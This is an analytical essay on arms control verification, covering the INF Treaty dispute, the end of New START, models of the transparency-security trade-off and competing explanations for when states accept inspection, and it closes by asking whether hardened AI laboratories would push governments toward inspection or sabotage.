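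By about 2004 Russia was openly interested in ending or changing the treaty. In *Russian Arms Control Compliance*, Ford (2020), then a senior State Department official, gives the American government's account of what Russia did next. Russia began secretly developing a ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729, probably by the mid-2000s, and flight tests began in 2008. American officials raised the matter with Moscow in May 2013 and publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014. Russia denied everything and later deployed several battalions of the missile.

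For years the public had almost no way to judge the accusation. The United States did not reveal the missile's Russian name until late 2017. By then, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018), it had also said that the missile could fly between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and was not either of the two that people had suspected. American officials privately gave Russia more details, including the places and dates of tests. They would not publish the evidence because it could show Russia how the United States had collected it. The Carter administration had faced the same difficulty when it complained about coded missile tests.

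In November 2018 Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, gave more detail. He said Russia had first tested the missile from a fixed launcher at ranges well over 500 kilometres, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. Russia had then tested the same missile from a mobile launcher on land, at ranges under 500 kilometres. Neither set of tests looked like a violation alone, but together they let Russia develop a banned missile. This is a plausible way to cheat, and NATO governments, some of which had seen American intelligence, accepted the conclusion. Outsiders still had to trust the American account of how far the missile flew in the early tests.

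In 2016 the United States called a meeting of the Special Verification Commission, the treaty's forum for disputes. Each side stated its complaints, but they made no progress, according to the Congressional Research Service. Russia complained about American missile-defence launchers in Romania. The US Navy used the same type of launcher to fire cruise missiles at sea, and Russia argued that the ones on land could fire them too. Some arms control experts suggested that each side inspect the other's disputed weapon once.

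On 23 January 2019 Russia displayed the launcher and canister of its 9M729 missile near Moscow for foreign military attachés and journalists. A Russian general said that the missile could fly no more than 480 kilometres. The United States and its main allies stayed away, saying correctly that a static display could not establish the missile's range. A cruise missile's range depends on its fuel and engine, which nobody can measure from outside a canister. A proper inspection might have let experts measure the fuel tank, but either result would have been awkward for Russia. A tank large enough for a long flight would have proved the case against it, while if the tank was too small, American officials might have asked whether this was the missile they had watched in the tests.

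By then the United States had formally declared Russia in material breach. It suspended its own obligations in February 2019 and withdrew on 2 August. Perkovich, in *No Losers*, observes that Russia has tended to cheat on arms control agreements while the United States has tended to leave them, as it left the ABM Treaty in 2002 when Russia was complying.

Ford reports that Russia complied with New START, which had inspectors, during the same years it was violating the INF Treaty, which no longer did. Inspectors might have made secret work riskier, but they would not necessarily have saved the INF Treaty, because its old inspection rules covered only the sites on the treaty's lists and were designed to find missiles that both sides had already measured. Russia also wanted to be free of the INF Treaty, but had a reason to comply with New START, which limited American forces that could strike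 Russia directly.

### How New START ended

START expired in December 2009, and for more than a year the United States and Russia did not inspect each other's nuclear bases. American senators from both parties had warned of the gap. Even Jon Kyl, a frequent critic of arms control, said the United States would lose an important source of information about Russian forces.

New START filled the gap in February 2011. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. It was to last ten years and could be extended once by up to five years.

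The two governments stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic. In 2021 they extended the treaty for as long as its terms allowed, but inspections never resumed. In August 2022, six months after invading Ukraine, Russia formally closed its bases to American inspectors, saying that Western sanctions prevented its own inspectors from travelling. In February 2023 it suspended its participation in the treaty but promised to respect the limits. The United States responded that year by withholding its own data and notifications.

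Washington then had to estimate Russian warhead numbers without seeing inside any missile. The State Department told Congress that it could not determine whether Russia had stayed under 1,550 warheads throughout 2024. It thought Russia might have gone slightly over for part of the year. Before 2020, American officials had Russia's own figure for each missile and could send inspectors to check it.

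New START expired on 5 February 2026. Reports that week described a handshake deal to respect its limits for six months while talks began. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, a podcast by two American arms control analysts, pointed out that such a deal would have no verification and no agreed definitions of what to count. Lewis expected some American submarines to go back to sea with more warheads, and said that Russia would not know. The navy had disabled four of the 24 missile tubes on each submarine to meet the treaty's limits, and Lewis thought it could put them back in use fairly easily.

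American officials later denied there was any such deal. *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that neither country appeared to have deployed extra warheads or launchers by late September. But extra warheads on existing missiles are the change outsiders would be least likely to notice.

### What each side can see now

Both governments can still use satellites to see each other's silos, submarines in port, bombers on airfields and construction at bases, and they can follow missile tests with radars and other sensors. But neither now receives the other's lists of missiles, notices of their movements or declared warhead numbers, and neither can send inspectors.

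When New START ended, Russia and the United States were also no longer bound by their promise not to interfere with each other's monitoring satellites or hide long-range weapons from them. A similar promise survives in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, but it applies only to checking compliance with that treaty. Either country could now build a shelter over every silo without breaking an arms control agreement. Their satellites have less legal protection than they had in 1972, although both countries depend on them more.

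Negotiations on a new treaty have not begun. The Kremlin said in September that they should have started "yesterday". The United States wants China to take part, and China refuses because its arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones. Russia says that if others join, Britain and France should too.

Matt Korda and Igor Morić have proposed checking a future agreement through "inspections without inspectors". One government would choose a silo or base, and the other would open the hatch or bring its launchers into view as a satellite passed overhead. The INF Treaty's rule on opening shelter roofs is a precedent, and START had a similar arrangement for mobile missiles and bombers. The plan avoids the problems with flights and visas that Russia cited in 2022, and no foreign officer would have to enter a nuclear base in wartime. It would still require cooperation, since the host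 could refuse to open the hatch just as it could refuse to admit an inspector.

These displays would work best for counting missiles and launchers. An open hatch can show that a silo holds a missile, but the nose cone still hides the warheads. Under New START, the host removed the nose cone and inspectors counted the objects underneath, which the host could cover to hide their design. To let a satellite count warheads, a crew would have to expose the front of the missile to the sky and arrange the covered warheads so that a camera hundreds of kilometres up could distinguish them.

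## What best explains when states accept inspection?

The superpowers ran an expensive arms race for four decades but let each other's inspectors into their missile bases only in its last few years. Political scientists disagree about why it took so long. Some point to what inspectors might learn beyond whether a state is complying, while others point to the weapons themselves or to politics inside each government.

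### The transparency-security trade-off

The world's governments spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2016, or 2.2 per cent of global output. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rivals rarely agree to arm less, when doing so could save much of this money and keep the same balance of power. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman consider this incomplete, because a state that wants to prove it is not cheating can let its rival in to look.

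One explanation is that states refuse inspection because of a transparency-security trade-off, in which access that proves compliance can also reveal secrets a rival could exploit. For example, an inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles may also learn how best to attack it.

Their model is a game between two states. State A monitors, and state B may arm. They bargain over disputed issues in many rounds. In each round, A either offers B a share of what is in dispute or takes costly action against it, such as war, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. If A makes an offer, B decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept. B then decides whether to invest in new weapons, which costs money and may not succeed in that round. If the investment succeeds, everyone finds out, and A has to offer B more from then on because B is stronger.

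If the investment fails, A may still detect the attempt. A never gets a false alarm. It is more likely to detect an attempt if B is open, because otherwise it must rely on its own spies and satellites. But when B is open, A also learns things that would help it in a war or an arms race.

Without an agreement, B stays closed and arms. In this game A already knows that B will arm, so B stays closed only to stop A from exploiting what inspectors would see.

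A deal can last only if both states do better by keeping it than by breaking it. To deter B from cheating, it must meet what Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. With simplified symbols, this is:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(N − P) − k

S is how much more the two states get in total from the deal than they would if it collapsed. A can use this gain to reward B for complying. The term in square brackets is the chance that B loses the reward if it cheats, where λ is the chance that B's investment succeeds and everyone sees the new weapons, and τ is the chance that A detects an investment that has failed. N is what B can expect once it is newly armed, P is what B gets if A catches it, and k is the cost of investing. The discount factor δ makes the next round count for less than the present one.

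If A's satellites and spies make τ high enough, the two states can reach a "closed deal" without inspectors. Otherwise they need an "open deal", which also has to meet a security requirement:

1 + δW − k + δ[λN + (1 − λ)C] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

W is what A could get by attacking or racing while B is open, and C is what B could expect without a deal. Roughly, the left side adds up what each state could get by leaving the deal, A by exploiting what it has learned and B by expelling the inspectors and arming. The right side is the total value the two states can divide between them over all future rounds. If the left side is larger, no division of the disputed issues will keep both states in the deal. Access that reveals more raises W, which limits how much access a deal can include.

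If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, the two states could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman model both states arming and inspecting each other. They find that if the trade-off between transparency and security is severe for either state, the states cannot reach a deal in which both accept inspection.

### A simplified version

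The argument can be simplified to one inequality:

access required for assurance ≤ access the inspected state can bear

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state gains 2 units if it cheats successfully and loses 3 if its rival catches it. Cheating no longer benefits the state once the chance of detection reaches 40 per cent, because 0.4 × 3 = 0.6 × 2. The rival's satellites provide a 10 per cent chance, and each base open to inspectors adds 5 percentage points, so the rival needs access to six bases. Each base also gives the rival 1 unit of military advantage, and the agreement is worth 7 units to the rival. With access to more than seven bases, the rival would gain more by exploiting what it learned than by keeping the agreement. A deal is possible because the inspected state can open up to seven bases without giving the rival that incentive, and the rival needs only six.

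| What changes | Bases required | Bases bearable | Deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 7 | Yes |
| Satellites stop working | 8 | 7 | No |
| Satellites improve to a 40 per cent chance | 0 | 7 | Yes, without inspectors |
| Successful cheating gains 3 units instead of 2 | 8 | 7 | No |
| The weapon resembles civilian goods, so each visit adds only 2 points | 15 | 7 | No |
| Each base reveals twice as much | 6 | 3 | No |
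| Shielding halves what each base reveals | 6 | 14 | Yes |
| Satellites stop working, but shielding halves what each base reveals | 8 | 14 | Yes |

When the rival loses its satellites, it needs more access, but the other state is no more willing to grant it. A rival whose satellites still work could also reduce the access it needs by rewarding compliance. If it gave 3 of its 7 units to the other state, that state would lose 6 units if caught cheating, and a 25 per cent chance of detection would be enough to deter it. The satellites already provide 10 per cent, so the rival would need to inspect only three bases. The agreement would then be worth 4 units to the other state, which could therefore accept opening four.

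Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing nuclear material with a ban on turning that material into bombs. Reactors and enrichment plants are few, large and slow. Bomb-making is small-scale and quick, could take place at many military bases, and can be mistaken for work on ordinary explosives. Inspectors checking for it would therefore need more access, and to places where a state keeps more of its other secrets. A country with a free press and privately owned factories can tolerate more inspection than one whose army runs the factories and guards the government.

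In practice nobody can measure these quantities, so leaders act on their own estimates of them.

### The evidence

Coe and Vaynman first apply their theory to Iraq, which had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors. The forces that hid those programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and the presidential palaces where he lived were big enough to hide weapons work. In captured recordings, he and his officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' requests would endanger the regime. The US government mostly took his refusals as evidence that he still had weapons.

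UNMOVIC thought that a country could seldom prove it had nothing left to hide. Coe and Vaynman disagree, arguing that enough permanent inspectors could have satisfied Washington. They point out that the Iraq Survey Group, which searched Iraq after the invasion, settled the question at modest cost. But the regime had fallen by then, so the group's success does not show what inspectors could have achieved while Saddam was in power.

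The paper's next case is the period between the world wars, when the great powers limited battleships by treaty in 1922 and 1930 without inspectors. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear of any new one before long. The same governments failed to agree on limits for armies and aircraft. A factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, so France insisted on inspection. Britain refused because inspectors would have seen how low its military stocks had fallen. The minister in charge of the navy spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". His colleagues feared that France would stop believing in the British promise of protection it relied on.

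For the Cold War, Coe and Vaynman cite a 1951 estimate in which the CIA called the aims of protecting American secrets and exposing Soviet ones "largely contradictory". They then compare failed talks with successful ones. In 1964 the United States proposed an inspected freeze on the numbers of missiles and bombers, and the Soviet Union refused. American officials privately concluded that inspections of some weapons plants would not serve American interests either. SALT I later limited launchers without inspectors, and Coe and Vaynman credit satellites with making this possible.

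The comparison between the 1964 freeze talks and SALT I is weaker than it looks. The appendix dates SALT I to 1979 instead of 1972, which makes the gap between the two sets of talks fifteen years instead of eight. American satellites were already photographing Soviet missile sites before the freeze talks began. As the appendix acknowledges, a freeze in 1964 would also have left the Soviet Union with fewer weapons than the United States, but by the 1970s it had caught up.

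*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) gives another reason for the success of SALT I: by then, analysts could easily tell Soviet long-range missiles from space rockets. In 1962 American intelligence had reported that the two used the same boosters and launch sites. By 1971 the missiles were in silos, while larger space rockets flew from well-known sites of their own. Analysts still needed satellites to see the difference, so the two explanations are compatible.

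Coe and Vaynman's account of the INF Treaty has a problem with its order of events. They place the American demand for "anytime anywhere" inspections in the failed talks of 1980–83, and argue that agreement became possible in the later talks because the United States offered narrower inspections and had a factory scanner that protected Soviet secrets. But Washington made that demand in March 1987, after Moscow had agreed at Stockholm to accept inspectors, and Soviet negotiators revived factory monitoring after Washington had dropped it. The scanner helped make one inspection post acceptable, but it cannot explain why Moscow accepted inspection in principle.

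The evidence about Soviet leaders is more persuasive. Akhromeyev told the Politburo in 1986 that inspectors would "see all that shame", meaning the disorganised state of Soviet divisions in Europe. The politicians outvoted him, having concluded that inspections would embarrass the generals without endangering the country. Shevardnadze later wrote that resistance to inspection had been "basically an effort to hide our weaknesses and inadequacies".

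Soviet forces had much the same secrets in 1986 as in 1983, but Soviet leaders worried less about revealing them. This makes the theory harder to test, because if the severity of the trade-off depends on what leaders believe, a historian who knows they signed can always conclude that they thought it mild. A fair test needs evidence of what leaders believed before they decided, such as the Politburo dispute or Saddam's recordings.

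### Weapons with civilian counterparts

To find out which technologies make the trade-off severe, Vaynman and Volpe rated 24 of them, from early firearms to cyber weapons, on two properties. The first is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, which determines how much monitoring an agreement needs. The second is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, which determines how many unrelated secrets an inspector might learn.

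| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships, aircraft: states rely on spying or restrict inspectors |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Production of nuclear material: intrusive inspection, which states can tolerate | Cyber weapons, drones, anti-satellite weapons since the 1970s: almost no agreements |

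They call the bottom right of this table a "dead zone", and expect artificial intelligence to fall into it. Their main example is anti-satellite weapons. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted a ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, but Washington could not find an acceptable way to prove that the shuttle was harmless, and three rounds of talks failed. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspecting spacecraft could pose "an unacceptable risk" by revealing information.

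Nuclear plants are just as hard to judge from outside, because the same plant can make fuel or bomb material. But an inspector in a nuclear plant learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they mentioned no danger to their wider defences. They also thought the inspectors could reassure Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

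Vaynman and Volpe hold other influences constant and do not claim that technology alone determines whether states agree. Technology cannot explain the timing of the INF Treaty, because the missiles were much the same in 1983 as in 1987. The hardest task at Votkinsk was telling two military missiles apart, which their comparison of military and civilian uses does not cover.

### Verification as a political settlement

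SIPRI's *The politics of verification* concludes that there is no general answer to how much checking is enough, and that states have to negotiate it each time. The Stimson Center, a Washington research group, notes that experts disagree about whether a treaty is verifiable because they make different assumptions about the other side's motives and the military value of cheating.

Gallagher (1990), in *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, argues that governments agree on verification when the key players at home and abroad want the treaty and find the burdens of checking tolerable. Players who do not want a treaty can block it without opposing it openly, by demanding more verification than the other side will accept or by refusing any at all. In her later book, Gallagher describes the slow work of building coalitions within and between governments around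 a compromise on verification. On this view, verification is adequate when enough of those players will support it.

Coe and Vaynman reply that the trade-off causes the domestic quarrel. If inspection gave away no secrets, a president could agree to as much as the most suspicious senator wanted. But this assumes that the senator would then support the treaty. In the early 1960s, the Joint Chiefs objected to the verification of a test ban, but they also wanted to keep testing. Gallagher notes that two decades later the Reagan administration said a complete ban was not a priority even if it could be verified. Coe and Vaynman also report in their appendix that Washington sometimes proposed inspections it would not have accepted itself, confident that Moscow would refuse.

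### Changes of government

In her 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and argues that they become more likely when politics inside a rival state is unsettled. A new leader or public unrest makes other governments less sure that the rival will behave as before.

The effect depends on what a government believed earlier. A government that trusted its rival may hedge by writing down an informal understanding and adding light monitoring. A government that was sure its rival would cheat had no reason to negotiate. If it now thinks the chance of cheating is nearer 50 per cent than 90, a treaty with intrusive inspection may be worth the risk, even if it doesn't believe that the new leader is a reformer, but a treaty without such inspection would not be.

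Vaynman's leading example is the INF Treaty. In September 1987, Reagan's advisers were still arguing over whether the new Soviet leaders intended to cooperate, while Gorbachev's advisers were trying to work out how Reagan's troubles at home would affect his policy. Vaynman thinks these doubts probably helped the treaty, which would explain why Washington wanted so much inspection from a leader it was starting to take seriously.

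### Testing the explanations against the cases

Five simpler explanations are also common. Inspection may have come when satellites could no longer count the weapons, or when satellites had already exposed most Soviet secrets. Gorbachev's beliefs or the strain of military spending on the Soviet economy may have been decisive. States may also accept inspection more easily under a total ban, because verifying a ban requires less intrusion than verifying a limit on the number of weapons.

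In the table, a dash means that the explanation does not apply to the case.

| Case | Trade-off | Civilian uses | Political settlement | Domestic change | Uncountable weapons | Exposed secrets | Gorbachev | Economic strain | Total ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955: Moscow refuses overflights | Fits | – | Fits | Fails | Fails | Fits | – | – | – |
| 1963: test ban without inspectors | Partly | – | Fits | – | Fails | Fails | – | – | Fails |
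| 1972: satellites only | Fits | Fits | Fits | – | Fits | Fails | – | – | Fails |
| 1986–87: inspectors admitted | Partly | Partly | Fits | Fits | Partly | Partly | Fits | Partly | Partly |
| 1992: Open Skies Treaty | Fails | – | Fits | Fits | Partly | Partly | Fails | Partly | Fails |
| 2020s: inspections end | Partly | Fails | Fits | Fails | Fails | Fails | – | Fails | – |

The inability to count weapons from a distance does not adequately explain when states accept inspection. In 1955 the United States could not reliably count Soviet bombers, and in 1963 it could not identify small underground tests, yet it got no inspectors either time. The explanation fails again in the 2020s, when inspections are absent even though satellites cannot count the warheads on a missile. For 1987, it explains why the Americans wanted inspection but not why the two sides agreed to it then, since the Americans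 had also been unable to count SS-20s throughout the talks that failed in 1983.

Exposing Soviet secrets was not enough to make Moscow accept inspectors. In 1961 American satellites revealed the weakness Khrushchev later said he was hiding, but that November he withdrew his offer of three inspections. By 1972 the Americans had twelve years of photographs, and Moscow still refused to admit inspectors. The photographs probably made Gorbachev's later concession easier, since Moscow had fewer secrets left to protect.

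Gorbachev's beliefs explain well why Moscow accepted inspection in 1986 and 1987, but his government blocked Open Skies in 1990. Moscow agreed to open all its territory only after he left office.

Economic strain came too early to explain the timing. In 1978, eight years before the Stockholm agreement, the CIA put Soviet military spending at 11 to 13 per cent of national output. Independent scholars put it at 15 to 17 per cent in the late 1980s. Russia closed its bases to inspectors in the 2020s even though it was fighting a costly war under sanctions.

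The argument about total bans fails in 1963, when a complete test ban would have needed inspectors and a partial ban did not, and in 1972, when the two sides accepted ceilings with no inspectors at all. It also doesn't fit the Stockholm Document and the Open Skies Treaty, which banned no weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that a limit of zero nuclear weapons needs closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred, because one hidden bomb matters more when nobody else has any. This is compatible with the INF inspectors' experience, because a ban makes each discovery easier to interpret but can also make each missed weapon more dangerous. That danger was small for the INF missiles because the Soviet Union could hit the same targets with missiles it was allowed to keep.

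The domestic change explanation wrongly predicts agreement in 1955. Stalin had died two years earlier, Bulganin had led the government only since February, and the Americans could see at Geneva that he and Khrushchev disagreed. This is the kind of uncertainty Vaynman has in mind. Changes of US president in 2021 and 2025 did not bring the inspectors back either, although New START was extended after the first. A few wrong predictions do not refute Vaynman, since she claims only that political upheaval makes agreements more likely on average.

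The theory about civilian uses fails in the 2020s because long-range missiles are still among the easiest weapons to limit by its standards.

The trade-off explains why the 1963 treaty covered only tests that each side could detect from outside. According to the appendix, an American paper from that year concluded that Moscow mainly feared inspectors would find targets. But the trade-off does not explain why Khrushchev could accept three visits a year but not five. Gallagher's account of bargaining and domestic opposition explains this better. In the 2020s the missiles and inspection procedures had not changed, but Russia was at war with a country the United States was arming, so it had more reason to fear what inspectors might learn.

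The trade-off theory fails to explain the 1992 Open Skies Treaty. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state opens itself to inspection only as part of a deal to limit arms, and the treaty limited none. Coe and Vaynman could answer that the treaty's flights helped members check the limits on tanks and artillery agreed in 1990, but those limits had their own inspectors.

Gallagher's theory fits every row of the table, partly because it is so loose. After any failure, a historian can find somebody who did not want the treaty or thought its drawbacks were too great.

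No single explanation covers both the form of inspection and its timing. The trade-off best explains the form, including why inspectors at Votkinsk stood outside the fence and why SALT counted launchers. On timing, the strongest evidence points to a change in who governed in Moscow and in what they thought they had to lose.

### Was blindness on one side ever enough?

In these cases, no state admitted inspectors only because the other side could not see what it was doing. Something also had to change on the closed side. The side that could not see turned to other measures. In the 1950s the United States flew U-2 spy planes over the Soviet Union. In 1963 it agreed to a test ban that did not cover underground tests. In the 1970s it settled for counting launchers and put off the problem of mobile missiles, and in 2003 it invaded Iraq.

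Closed states accepted inspectors after an internal change or a defeat in war. In the Soviet case, the leadership's view of the risk had changed by 1986, and the whole system of government had changed by 1992. Iraq admitted inspectors in 1991 because it had lost a war, as did Germany after the First World War, when the victors sent inspectors to supervise its disarmament. *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman, 2021) points out that early Soviet leaders also feared that openness would lead their own citizens to doubt the system's authority. A foreign government could do little about that fear by offering better terms for inspection.

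Antarctica comes closest to an exception. In 1959 the Soviet Union accepted on-site inspection there under the same leaders who refused it at home. But it had no important military secrets in Antarctica, so it could allow inspection there without changing its views.

Gaps in what the United States could see still mattered, because they gave it a reason to ask for inspection. It stopped insisting on inspectors in 1972, when it could see enough without them. In 1987 it could not see enough, and it had demands ready when Gorbachev proved willing to listen. Even then, inspection became possible only after Washington narrowed its broadest plan, which would have let Soviet inspectors into a factory that made breakfast cereal. American officials nicknamed that plan "Fruit Loops" because of the factory.

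Today each side again knows less about the other's warheads, and neither has accepted inspectors to find out more. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that the design of inspections matters only once governments want a bargain, and that the lack of one has not alarmed leaders in Washington, Moscow and Beijing enough. Each also fears that if it shows interest first, it will have to make concessions in other disputes, such as the war in Ukraine. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026), from VCDNP, a disarmament centre in Vienna, warns that a long stall could leave governments with fewer people able to negotiate such agreements.

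Weisiger thinks a nuclear crisis might change leaders' minds, as the Cuban missile crisis did in 1962. That crisis brought Khrushchev back to his offer of two or three inspections a year, but seven months later he withdrew it and proposed a treaty that needed no inspections.

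## Would AI labs that cannot be spied on push governments towards inspection?

Several AI companies are trying to keep foreign spies out of their laboratories. If they succeed, rival governments will lose one way of learning how far those companies have got. Those governments might then ask to send inspectors, and the companies' own governments might agree. The Cold War gives little support to this idea, since no state in the cases above admitted inspectors only because its rival could not spy on it. But AI differs from missiles in who holds the secrets and what a spy can do with them.

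An AI company's most valuable secret is usually a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies the weights can use the model without repeating the training run that produced it. A training run is a long computation on thousands of specialised chips, and engineers often measure its size by the number of arithmetic operations. A hardened lab is an AI developer secured well enough that a hostile state's intelligence service learns little from inside it. The United States probably has no hardened labs as of December 2026.

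### How secure the laboratories are

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, grades the protection of model weights on five levels. A company at level 3 can keep out criminal gangs, but it needs level 4 or 5 to resist hackers working for a government. On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the reviews without access to its internal systems, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). But Anthropic does not claim that it could keep Chinese intelligence out. In its own risk report in August, it had said that its safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders or the most advanced state attackers, and that no leading developer did better.

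Less capable intruders have already got into AI labs' systems. In April 2026, a group of unauthorised users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access on the day its limited release began, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. In July, the start-up Hacktron broke into OpenAI by taking over two employees' accounts, according to *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026). Hacktron was taking part in a bug-hunting programme and used Anthropic's Claude to help, according to *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026).

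AI companies are tightening their security. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces", according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence to watch for threats among its own staff. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need approval to enter the building that houses its Superintelligence Lab. The companies have to guard against spying in person as well as through computers. A bug turned up in an OpenAI meeting room, and Anthropic told investors that people using false identities had been applying for jobs.

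Keeping a government out would take much more. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, says they would have to cut their systems off from outside networks, control their supply chains more tightly and give fewer employees access to sensitive material. Mehta notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) that these measures could slow the companies' research, which gives each company a reason to delay them as long as its competitors do.

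The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold therefore wants the state to take over part of the work of securing AI labs. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025) proposed government-audited data centres, security clearances for staff, and a classification system that would make the most dangerous models state secrets. He also supported a bill that would have the National Security Agency (NSA) write a security playbook for AI developers. He warned that secure data centres take years to build, while models improve in months. Labs will probably remain only partly protected from spies for some time.

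Evidence about Chinese laboratories is thinner. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Arnold judges that they are probably much harder to infiltrate than Western ones, because they have close ties to a government that faces few restrictions on watching its own citizens. American analysts can learn a good deal from the many models that Chinese companies publish for anyone to download, but a company can keep its best model private. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, thinks China may well have private systems that are "really, really good", according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). In June 2026, David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, estimated the American lead at six to nine months.

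In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model developed for much less than leading American models cost, and officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. So the American government may already know little about what happens inside Chinese laboratories, and tighter security at OpenAI or Anthropic would mainly stop the Chinese government from seeing inside American ones.

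### What a hardened lab could still not hide

A company can hide its weights, methods and unreleased models, but it cannot hide its buildings. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect satellites to find undeclared data centres easily. A rival can also estimate how much power a site uses, follow the trade in chips, and test whatever the company sells. Clues about computation can help a rival judge how capable a model is. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of more than 95 per cent between the amount of computation that went into a model and its scores on standard tests.

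Nobody can tell from outside what the chips are doing, though. The same building can be used to train a new model, answer customers' questions or do work for an intelligence agency. American analysts had a similar problem when they could count Soviet silos but not the warheads inside. R1 also showed that a developer with better methods can get more from less equipment. Daley points out that some models gain new abilities when they spend longer computing each answer, without a new training run that anyone could notice.

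Rivals can learn things about an AI model as customers that they could not learn by breaking into the laboratory. In September 2026 three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused Chinese companies of sending millions of requests to American models and using the answers to train their own, a technique called distillation. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), dates the practice to at least late 2024. Distillation shows a rival what a model can do and passes on some of its abilities. Tighter security at the laboratory does not stop it, because the company is selling access to the model.

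Hardening labs against spying would most reduce what rivals know about unreleased models. On 2 December 2026 the NSA warned that AI companies had made undisclosed discoveries that posed a "significant threat" to the codes protecting banking and government communications. Unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic had found the weaknesses, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (2026), though both companies said the public was in no immediate danger. Satellite photographs could not have revealed these discoveries. Beijing knows about them because American officials and companies announced them to speed the move to safer codes. Unless it has stolen the details or found the weaknesses itself, it does not know what they are.

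### From secrecy to inspection in five steps

The argument that secrecy will lead to inspection runs like this:

1. Each government wants to know how far its rival's laboratories have got.
2. Spies now give it part of the answer.
3. Hardening cuts off the spies.
4. The blinded government asks for inspection.
5. The government with the secrets agrees.

The first step of the argument is sound, because Washington and Beijing have at least as much reason to want to know about each other's AI as Washington and Moscow had to want to know about each other's missiles. The second step, that spying on the laboratories won't work, holds better for China than for the United States if Arnold is right that American laboratories leak more.

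The third step was true for only part of the Cold War. Soviet secrecy led the United States to develop better ways of spying, first the U-2 and then satellites, long before it led to inspection. By the time Moscow agreed to admit inspectors in 1986, American satellites had been photographing the Soviet Union for 26 years, and the Americans could see far more than they had in 1955.

The historical record gives more support to the fourth step, because Washington did ask for inspections. But the United States was the more open country and had less to lose than Moscow from an exchange of access. If American AI labs secure themselves against spying, the government that loses information will be China's, which is the more secretive of the two. A Chinese request to inspect a lab in California would invite an American request to inspect one in China, so Beijing may prefer to go without the information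 and keep its own labs closed. It has so far refused to join negotiations on nuclear weapons on the grounds that its arsenal is smaller, and a government that is behind in AI could give the same reason.

The fifth step took 31 years, counting from Eisenhower's offer in Geneva to the Stockholm agreement. It also needed a new Soviet leader who thought inspectors would do less harm than his generals feared. An AI race may not last that long. Many people who expect AI to become dangerous think it will happen within a few years, and by then a lab hardened against spying could have finished the work its rivals wanted to inspect.

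The United States gave another reason for caution in 1987, when it cut back its own inspection plan once the Soviet Union seemed ready to accept it. Leading American AI laboratories belong to private companies, whose methods are worth a great deal to domestic competitors as well as to China. These companies would have as much reason as the defence contractors of 1987 to fear that inspection would expose their secrets, and more money to resist it.

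### Inspection under threat of sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's answer to the fifth step is that a government may agree because its rival threatens to sabotage its AI projects. They argue that no major power would let a rival build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, since the rival might use it to dominate everyone else or might lose control of it. Other states would sabotage the project first, and each state, knowing this, would hold back. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

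A rival's sabotage could start small. Its intelligence officers would first find out what the project was doing. Hackers or insiders might then corrupt the project's training data or make its chips fail more often. The developer could mistake this for bad luck, because training runs often go wrong anyway. If that failed, the rival could openly attack the cooling or power supply, and finally fire missiles at the data centre.

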